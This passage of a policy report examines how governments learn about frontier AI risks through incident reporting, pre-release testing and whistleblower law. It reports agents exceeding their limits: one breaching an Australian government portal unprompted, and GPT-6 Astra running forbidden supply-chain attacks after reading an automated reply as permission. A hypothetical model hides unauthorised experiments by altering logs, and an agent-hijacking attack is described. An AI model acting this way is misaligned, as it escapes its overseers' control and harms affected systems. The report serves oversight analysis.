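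OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff first noticed the email the next afternoon. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute first heard of the incident nine days after the email was sent.

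OpenAI told the Australian government about its agent's intrusion 83 days after it happened, having taken up to 54 days to find it and at least 29 more to report it. Australia had no law requiring such a report, and the incident would not have been reportable in California either. The decision to disclose was entirely the company's, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. OpenAI's own review found no access to patient records.

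If an incident like this had been reportable, and OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, New York's deadline would have fallen on 15 August, the Code's five-day deadline on 17 August and California's on 27 August. Even California's deadline would have given the government two weeks' more notice. None of these deadlines would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew about the incident. A deadline that runs from discovery can also discourage a company from searching its old records, since it doesn't have to report incidents it never finds. Mandatory monitoring of models in training and testing, which OpenAI has proposed for California, would partly correct this.

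The email described the event as a security vulnerability that a model had found. It offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and said there was no sign that the model had reached personal information or kept its access. The agency could use this report to repair the portal. The more significant fact about capability was that an agent given an ordinary research task had broken into a government system unprompted. That shows a tendency as well as a skill, and a conventional hacking test would not measure the tendency.

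Australia now plans its own reporting duty. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident, including mandatory reporting within a fixed time, but it had not decided how long companies would have. Companies that report promptly should receive some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That addresses part of the incentive problem, as long as a company can't qualify for the protection by delaying its discovery of an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report.

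### What investigators can demand

Under a reporting duty, the developer decides whether an incident qualifies and, if it does, reports the facts listed in the statute. An investigator can request the underlying records without showing that the incident met the statutory definition. The California attorney general's investigation, for example, brought out OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control during testing.

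The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is running the broadest current inquiry. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November it had not announced action against either company or given a date for the testimony, and it appears to have done neither by early December.

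The demands could cover much of what the Hugging Face disclosures left out, including what METR's researchers saw but did not publish. But federal law generally requires the FTC to keep material it obtains this way confidential, so the public would probably see it only if the agency sued or published findings. Anthropic, which filed for a stock market listing on the day the FTC demanded the testimony, warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

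Congress has obtained less information. House members asked OpenAI to provide its internal logs of the Hugging Face breach by 24 August but received only some of them, on 31 August, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Representative Greg Casar objected that giving chosen investigators six days of supervised access did not amount to public release. Senator Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions on 9 September and set a deadline of 1 October. In one, he asked for every incident since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised test environments or outside systems.

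That question has no threshold of harm, so a complete answer would reveal more than any report under SB 53. But the letter was a request, which a company can answer selectively unless the committee issues a subpoena. OpenAI responded publicly that it had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Its answers to Hawley do not appear to be public. His chairmanship will end in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate, though their oversight plans include AI companies' disclosure of incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to look more closely at frontier developers, including how they test models before release and monitor them afterwards.

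The Australian parliament has put more on the public record than either American inquiry. At an October hearing, OpenAI admitted that its initial responses fell short (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). On 23 November, at a senator's request, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and messages that showed how long the notification had taken to reach senior officials. The committee had already asked for independent audits and clear reporting deadlines in a letter to the prime minister (UA.News, *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*). Its final report was due at the end of November. The Australian police have not opened an investigation because nobody has formally reported a crime.

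### A federal duty without a law

The White House has also told developers to report incidents. President Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October, and Anthropic's visa applications prompted its first action, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The Force described reporting as a national security duty rather than voluntary, but it specified no penalty or way to check compliance.

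Jay Clayton, who heads the Force, said later that month that it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). That suggests the existing instruction is not legally binding. The Force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due in February 2027. Until then, a developer that refuses the White House takes a political risk, which may matter more to it than a fine of $1 million. Complying is also risky because the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps to lead the Force, so incidents that a company reports to the White House may reach the official whose agency is investigating it.

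A federal standard could replace part of SB 53. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer may then comply with that instead, and might not have to report to California as well. The Force's October instruction would be hard to designate because it apparently sets no deadline and does not define an incident.

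### California's first annual count

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce reports on critical safety incidents for the legislature and the governor. These will contain only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents the office has reviewed, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, security or public safety.

There are so few frontier developers that the numbers could identify a company, which may lead Cal OES to say very little. A count of zero could mean that no model deceived its developer in a dangerous way during 2026, or that developers read the deception clause narrowly and reported nothing. A count above zero would show that some company considered the clause satisfied, but readers still might not learn what the model had done.

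### An incident involving model B

On 10 May 2027, engineers at the hypothetical company discover that model B, while doing research for them, altered its logs to hide experiments it ran without permission. Nobody is hurt. The model did this during ordinary work, so the exception for tests does not apply, and the company has to decide whether the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

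If the company decides that the episode qualifies as a reportable incident, it must report it to Cal OES by 25 May, five weeks before the first quarterly summary that would cover B's work. California would then first learn of B from the incident report. The company would have to state that the incident involved internal use, but it could describe B as "an unreleased frontier model" and omit how much of its research B does. If New York's act applied to B, the deadline would be three days.

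If the company decides that the risk has not materially increased, it has nothing to report as an incident. That judgement, if made in good faith, would be hard to challenge, especially if the company's framework sets a high threshold for this kind of danger.

Suppose that on the same day thieves copy B's weights and nobody is hurt. California's duty does not apply, although the company would probably call the FBI for its own protection. If the company has signed the Code and B already counts as on the EU market, it must inform the AI Office within five days. If the theft happens in May, before B starts maintaining a product sold in Europe, the company can argue that B is not yet on the EU market. It may then have no duty to report the theft under any of these incident rules.

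## Government testing before release

Under most disclosure duties, a developer tests its own model and reports the results. Some governments also test models directly. The developer gives government staff access to the model, usually before release, and the staff run experiments they designed.

Testers with access to a model can look for abilities that the company never thought to measure, and they can count how often the model succeeds. They usually learn little about how the model was built, because they can do this by sending it instructions and reading its output, without seeing its weights or training recipe.

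Test results also depend on which version of the model the testers receive. Developers train public models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that block them. Suppose the public version of a model refuses nine out of ten requests to break into a network and succeeds half the time when it tries. Testers would record a success rate of 5% with that version and 50% with one that never refuses. The 50% figure is closer to what a criminal could achieve after finding a way around the safeguards.

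American and British testers depend on developers to volunteer their models, whereas the European Commission can demand access.

### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. It signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The two older agreements continue in renegotiated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

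According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI evaluates models before and after public release, and developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, where staff can presumably use secret information about weapons or foreign hacking.

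By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased, though NIST did not say how many unreleased models these covered. Developers therefore sometimes let officials examine models that the public can't use and may not know about.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the 2024 agreements promised CAISI access to "major new models" before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The promise suits a product launch, but it is less clear how it applies to a model the company never intends to release.

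One test became public because OpenAI chose to describe it in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and later attacked the released version. The testers found two previously unknown security flaws. They first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The exercise helped OpenAI repair the product, but it provided more information about the product's defences than about the model's capabilities.

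### CAISI stops publishing

Until June 2026, CAISI itself published some assessments, including one of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing while agencies carried out President Trump's new executive order. They also had it take down the announcement of the May agreements. CAISI continued to test models for the government.

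The halt outlasted the order's deadlines. In November CAISI still was not publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. By then the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that CAISI wrote with two security agencies to help developers handle incidents during training and testing, but their guidance contains no results for any model.

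CAISI also has a small budget. The Associated Press puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million by including half of a two-year government loan. With either budget, CAISI could not examine every major model from five companies in much depth, so the government may know less about these models than the number of agreements suggests.

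### What Britain publishes

UK AISI is a research body with no regulatory powers. Unlike CAISI, it still publishes results for named models. The table summarises three of its reports from 2026. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker hides malicious code in software that other people install.

| Model | Test | Result | Limits that AISI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Simulated attack on a company network, in 32 steps | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | No active defenders; no penalty for setting off alarms |
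| GPT-6 Astra (28 September) | Simulated security work with some targets out of bounds | Completed a forbidden supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs | The model may have noticed that it was in a simulation |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra (1 December) | Hardened simulated network with no planted way in | Both succeeded in every completed run | No human defenders; a router error gave the models a better start |

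These reports disclose much more about capability levels than SB 53 requires of a developer. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that the 32 steps would take a person 20 hours, and reports that the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking puzzles that no model could solve before April 2025. AISI limited the network attacks to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still rising at that limit, so the published score probably understates what an attacker with a larger budget could do with the model.

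The September report on GPT-6 Astra measured the model's tendency to attack as well as its skill. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives a rate of 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, both well below Astra's. Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit, the model still occasionally completed an attack. A developer could publish an accurate hacking score without disclosing any of this behaviour.

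In the December test, the models had to take control of a simulated research company's network, starting without a password. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Both successful models devised new techniques. AISI warned that the network was smaller and tidier than most real ones, and that it had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the Windows protections.

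AISI's reports are a limited source of disclosure. All three came out after the developer had announced the model, so none of them revealed that a model existed. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* also reports that the prime minister saw the December findings before publication, and that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks earlier. AISI needs developers' goodwill to get the next model, which gives it a reason to be tactful, although its report on GPT-6 Astra was unflattering.

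AISI also publishes findings across many models. Its first trends report, released in December 2025, drew on two years of research. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* summarises the report's finding that some systems outperformed researchers with doctorates on tests of biology and chemistry knowledge. Such pooled results show that this ability is feasible but reveal little about any single company's model.

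The American public therefore learns more about its own companies' models from a British agency than from CAISI. Transformer found a similar difference in developers' system cards. OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several weaknesses that AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. CAISI may have found fewer or reported them privately.

### What Executive Order 14409 offers developers

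The executive order of June 2026 gave the US government a second way to examine models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, consults other officials and then decides which models pass the classified threshold and become covered frontier models.

The voluntary framework that the order called for gives the government 30 days with a covered model. It also lets a developer ask whether a model under development is covered, and work with the government to choose the trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

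The 30 days are counted back from the first release to partners, which may come well before the public launch. A company that planned to give a covered model to banks and power companies on 1 September would give the government access from 2 August at the earliest, even if the public launch were in November. A developer that does not plan to release the model outside the company has no release date to count from.

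The order makes access to what the developer hands over subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to publish anything, including the names of the models they have designated.

Because the threshold measures only hacking ability, a model that could guide someone through making a nerve agent, or do most of a laboratory's research, would not be a covered frontier model unless it could also hack well enough to meet the threshold. The Congressional Research Service sees other possible gaps, since developers can decline to take part and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It also expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about architecture, training data and the results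 of their own tests. If so, the government could learn something about how the models are made, which testing alone seldom reveals.

Section 3 of the order ends by stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the government in court. A developer can refuse to take part without breaching the order, but it can't sue to hold officials to the 30 days.

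### The framework the government did not publish

Officials announced on 3 August that they had finished the framework. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the tests or the date when companies would start using the framework. The White House had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had access to it.

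Hale (2026) reported in September, in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, that federal agencies had been sued over how little they had revealed. Five Democratic senators had already asked in a letter for an unclassified explanation of how the administration limits access to advanced models. They argued that a "black-box" process would push customers towards Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

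The government can reasonably keep the tests themselves secret, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to fail them, and a hostile state could learn which attacks worry the NSA most. Hiding the rules around the tests is harder to justify. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points out that the US has long published technical thresholds in its export rules, such as the key length of encryption software, so that companies knew their obligations while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. She proposes publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the time limit, the criteria for choosing trusted partners, an appeals process and yearly statistics on the models reviewed.

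Without such rules, a developer can't predict whether its model will qualify, and the public can't tell whether any model has been through the process. De Mooy counted roughly 100 approved organisations in early August, with no published criteria for choosing them. A place on that list is commercially valuable because it lets a company use and learn about a model before its competitors do.

### The June letter to Anthropic

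The government had already imposed strict limits on two models before the framework was ready. In a letter of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence to provide Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any "foreign person" anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees. This led Anthropic to switch off both models.

Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) traces the letter to the day before, when Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. The letter did not come out of government testing. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, according to Transformer, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision.

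Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The public learned that a weakness might exist, but not what it was or whether anyone independent had confirmed it. Sexton's *Check Before Launch* (2026), a paper for the think tank Third Way, objects that the administration never explained why it lifted the restrictions or what had made the model safer.

The directive's legal basis is doubtful. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act and its rules on "deemed exports", under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it. Rasser cites the Harvard Law Review's objection that when a foreigner sends a question to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the directive and that Congress must clearly authorise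 a decision of such economic importance. If a court agreed, the government would lose its strongest means of forcing a developer to withdraw a model.

Export controls restrict who may receive a model. They don't require a developer to tell the government what the model can do, though a company seeking a licence would probably have to explain why it was safe to give foreign users access.

### GPT-5.6 and the question of licensing

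Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. It showed the government its plans and the model's abilities in advance, and officials asked it to start with a small group. On 26 June OpenAI opened a limited preview to trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

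The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, because the government sets the standard for new models and decides who gets them early and when the public gets them. After the letter to Anthropic, other companies know what may happen if they displease officials. The article also warns that a secret process can be abused, for example by giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other.

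Sexton notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had abilities similar to Fable 5's but received no such order, which suggests that relations with the White House matter as well as risk. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since early in the year over limits on the use of its models.

The case that the system is voluntary begins with the fact that Congress has passed no licensing statute. De Mooy points out that an executive order can't create a new mandatory regime unless it enforces powers that a statute already grants. Only a step such as invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence, might give the government a basis to compel access. OpenAI said it ran the limited preview at the government's request, and it could have refused and gone to court. It delayed its broad release by about two weeks, much less than a drug maker usually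 waits for approval.

The letter to Anthropic is also weaker evidence of licensing than it first appears. Anthropic already had an agreement with CAISI, and Amazon's report prompted the letter, so the government was not punishing a refusal to submit a model for testing. But cooperating with CAISI did not protect Anthropic from receiving it.

Government testing before release is probably voluntary under the law, but a developer that wants to launch a powerful model in the United States has strong practical reasons to ask the government first. The administration's treatment of GPT-5.6 looked much like an approval. A company that keeps a model for its own staff is in a different position because it has no launch for the government to delay.

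### The Commission's power to demand access

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer complies with the Act, when the information it has requested is not enough. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. A developer that refuses access faces the same maximum fine as one that breaches its other duties under the Act.

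The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, adopted in July, sets out how far that access can go. The Commission's decision must name the technical means, components, conditions and time limit. It can ask for:

- use of the model through a programming interface, the ordinary way in which customers' software reaches a model;
- internal access, including every level of access that the developer's own employees have;
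- the source code and the weights;
- the infrastructure on which the model runs, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a session.

This goes far beyond anything CAISI or UK AISI is publicly known to receive. With employee-level access, the Commission could use the version the company's researchers use, with its tools and without the public version's safeguards. Access to the weights would let it run tests without relying on the developer's servers, or examine the model's internal workings. An evaluator with all of this would hold a large part of the method, which would make it a valuable target for theft.

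The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs of what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A developer can normally see every question that customers ask its model. If it could read the Commission's tests, it might work out what the Commission suspected or train the next version to do well on the same questions.

Outside experts can carry out the evaluation. The regulation requires the Commission to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the two have had a contract in the previous 12 months. The Commission normally chooses experts through an open call, though it can appoint members of its scientific panel directly. Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security measures. A developer may object that an expert lacks independence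 or the required expertise, but it cannot veto the appointment.

The access the Commission demands must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so it would have trouble justifying a demand for a model's weights to check something it could learn by asking the model a few hundred questions. The Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluations under Article 92 as of early December 2026, and the regulation does not require it to publish the results.

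### Whether American limits shut out foreign testers

American policy already affects which models British testers see. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving UK AISI early access, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter in which AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

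Later that month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request concerned Claude Opus 5.5 and two new OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published its article.

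AISI still gets some models before release. It tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, at about the time that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. After the December report, OpenAI also said that AISI had examined a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests that British testers get models after American ones and are barred from only some of them. But if the British government gets a model only on launch day, it can't warn hospitals and banks in advance. CAISI and AISI have agreed to share research and testing, which could fill part of the gap if CAISI passed on its results. It is not publicly known whether it does.

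European testers, unlike British ones, have a legal right of access to models, but that right could conflict with American law. The US government could again require developers to get a licence before providing a model to any foreign person, a category that would include most of the Commission's evaluators. If the Commission then demanded access under Article 92, the developer would have to get the licence, refuse the Commission and risk a fine, or take the model off the EU market. American officials might grant the licence quickly to spare an American company a fine of billions of euros, or they might use the delay to bargain with the EU.

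The unpublished framework makes this harder to predict. Conner asks whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments, and the answer isn't public. If it does, a developer that joined to keep good relations with Washington could find that it had promised to withhold what European law requires it to provide.

### Bills that would make testing compulsory

None of the bills in Congress on testing has become law, and most are weaker than their titles suggest.

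The broadest proposal is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI, which would license private auditors called independent verification organisations. Developers would have to hire one of these auditors, but according to Transformer they would not have to follow its recommendations. Democrats objected to the draft's limits on state laws, leaving it with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, and its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

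Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, an auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model by emergency order, even during development. Sexton, who favours compulsory vetting, objects that neither bill requires anyone to decide before a launch whether the public should get the model. He also worries that auditors paid by the companies they examine could approve models without proper scrutiny.

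A more modest proposal, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The bill, which a House committee considered in June, would make CAISI harder to sideline but leave testing voluntary. The Congressional Research Service also lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluations before release but mainly addresses discrimination by automated decisions. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse.

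Supporters of compulsory testing disagree about who should do it. Sexton sets out the case for CAISI, which could easily use classified information but would be exposed to pressure from the White House. Private auditors would face less political pressure but more financial influence from the industry. Rasser prefers an independent agency with fixed terms for its leaders, a 30-day review before each release, and a 72-hour procedure for urgent threats. The agency could escalate from requiring a software fix to temporarily restricting a model, which would give officials options between doing nothing and ordering a worldwide shutdown.

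Any of these reforms would increase what the government knows, but the public would benefit only if the law also required publication. Rasser's version would require the agency to publish unclassified findings. All of the proposals also raise the question of what counts as a release. A review that starts 30 days before launch does not cover a model that the company never launches. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power could cover such a model if an auditor knew about it.

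### Who could test model B

The hypothetical company releases the weaker copy of model B on 1 October 2027. If it has an agreement with CAISI, officials will probably expect to see the copy before then. If it joins the White House framework, the government can have access to the copy from 16 August, provided that the copy passes the threshold and the company plans to give it to trusted partners on 15 September.

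Neither arrangement requires the company to hand over B. The agreements can cover unreleased models, and the company might offer B to CAISI in May, when it gives the model to an outside laboratory. CAISI's testers could then find out how well B hacks without safeguards. They would be less likely to measure its ability to do AI research unless the company suggested it. But if the company wants to keep B secret, it has little to gain from offering it. UK AISI would also need an invitation, and American officials might ask the company to delay UK AISI's access.

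The Commission could demand access to B itself, but its legal position is weak until July, when B starts maintaining a product sold in Europe and arguably enters the EU market. The Commission could then order the company to give evaluators the same access the company's own researchers have, and the evaluators could give B a research project and see how much it finishes without help. But the Commission would first have to know enough about B to justify the demand. Even if the company had notified it of the training run, the Commission would probably have to send questions, wait for the answers and find them inadequate, which could easily take until October.

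Releasing the copy would strengthen the Commission's position. Its guidelines treat B and the copy as one model, so the Commission could argue that B had been on the EU market since the copy went on sale, and ask for B's weights as well.

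## Employees who report concerns

A regulator needs a reason to question a developer or demand access to a model, and often only people who work for the developer can provide one. Whistleblower laws protect some of these people from punishment for speaking up, but each law sets conditions, and several kinds of information about a model's capabilities meet none of them.

### The parts of a protected disclosure

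Legal protection for a person who reports a concern depends on who they are, what they report, whom they tell and what they believe. A nurse who has seen her hospital reuse needles and tells a health inspector meets the usual conditions. If she tells a newspaper instead, she may lose her protection even though her account is accurate.

The belief normally has to be reasonable, but it doesn't have to be correct. An engineer with good grounds to think a model is dangerous keeps her protection even if later tests show it is safe. The other conditions vary much more between the main laws.

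| Law | Who may speak | About what | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a breach of SB 53 | California's attorney general; federal authorities; managers; covered colleagues who can deal with the problem |
| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A breach of the law | Government agencies; managers; colleagues who can deal with the problem |
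| Connecticut's 2026 act | Any employee about illegality; risk staff about danger | Suspected illegality; a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | The authorities about illegality; unspecified about danger |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Anyone with a work connection to the company, including contractors | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The company; the authorities; in some cases the public |
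| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees, former employees and contractors | Security vulnerabilities; breaches of federal law; substantial and specific dangers | The company; federal authorities |

### California's two laws

SB 53 added a section on whistleblowers to California's Labor Code. The text in AGORA defines a "covered employee" as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That plainly includes someone who tests models for hacking ability or monitors agents for misbehaviour. It may not include an engineer who trains the model, or a researcher who uses it every day and is the first to see it do something alarming.

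The section defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly than the company's reporting duty does, because a theft of weights counts if it causes loss of property, even if nobody is hurt. This brings the staff who guard the weights into the protected group, but it does not widen what they may report.

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, which in practice means a possible disaster on the scale the act defines. She may also report that the company has broken the act. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the act as protecting safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold, which overlooks this second ground. For many employees, a breach will be easier to show,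 because the company's files can reveal that an assessment is missing, while the danger of a future disaster is a matter of judgement.

SB 53 does not list Cal OES as a protected recipient, although developers send it their incident reports and members of the public may also report incidents to it. A covered employee who tells Cal OES but not the attorney general would have to rely on California's general law for protection. SB 53 does not define "federal authority", so it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts, but foreign regulators and journalists clearly do not.

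The act gives an employee a strong position in court. She first has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. The court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to do so. It can also award attorney's fees. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) notes that these remedies add to those under existing law. SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million do not apply to retaliation, so enforcement depends largely on the employee's willingness to sue.

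Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously, and a good-faith belief is enough to use it. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation. Every three months, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report. Anonymity will offer little protection on a small team. For example, if only four people saw a test result, a report describing it has four possible authors.

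California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers every employee but protects only reports of a breach of the law. SB 53 preserves it and expressly mentions staff outside SB 53's own covered group who report breaches of the new act. A product engineer is therefore protected if she tells the attorney general that her company published a false safety claim, but not if she reports a grave danger that involves no breach of the law.

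From 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the employee reports he has reviewed. The employee reports are exempt from public-records requests, and officials may pass on only limited information.

### Connecticut's narrower protection

Connecticut's governor signed an act on AI and online safety on 27 May 2026 (Faegre Drinker, *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation*, 2026). Its whistleblower section took effect on 1 October and covers frontier developers that do business in the state, wherever they are based. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) describes the section as similar to California's, but the wording differs in important ways.

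SB 53 forbids retaliation and contracts that prevent a protected disclosure. The corresponding section of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) instead forbids a rule, policy or contract that lets the company punish staff for reporting. A developer that had no such rule but dismissed a risk specialist for reporting could argue that it had not broken the section. The section also doesn't expressly forbid an agreement that only requires silence. It doesn't specify whom risk staff may tell about a danger, though its wording suggests managers and colleagues inside the company.

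Connecticut's general whistleblower law fills some of the gap. *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026), from the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, describes it as protecting employees who report actual or suspected illegality to the proper authorities. The law doesn't help an employee whose concern is a danger that breaks no law.

The legislature also weakened the bill before passing it. The version that the research office analysed in April listed a model's escape from its developer's control as a possible cause of catastrophe, as California does. The enacted definition omits this, so an escape counts only if the model also helps to make a weapon or commits a serious crime or cyberattack. The April version would also have required a large developer to investigate every internal report and act immediately on any danger it confirmed. The final text requires an anonymous reporting channel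 by 1 January 2027 and "reasonable updates" to the person who used it. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, and only the attorney general can sue under this section.

### The EU Directive and the AI Office's tool

The consolidated EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who have a working relationship with a company, whatever their job, when they report a breach of EU law (European Union, 2024). It covers workers, the self-employed and shareholders, among others, as well as people who work for contractors and suppliers. Since 2 August 2026, it has also covered reports of AI Act breaches.

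The AI Office opened a channel for such reports before the protection existed. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) reported its launch in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models can send a report and documents anonymously, in any EU language. The Office can ask them follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that the Office's two other complaint routes, one of which is for companies that build on someone else's model, require a name.

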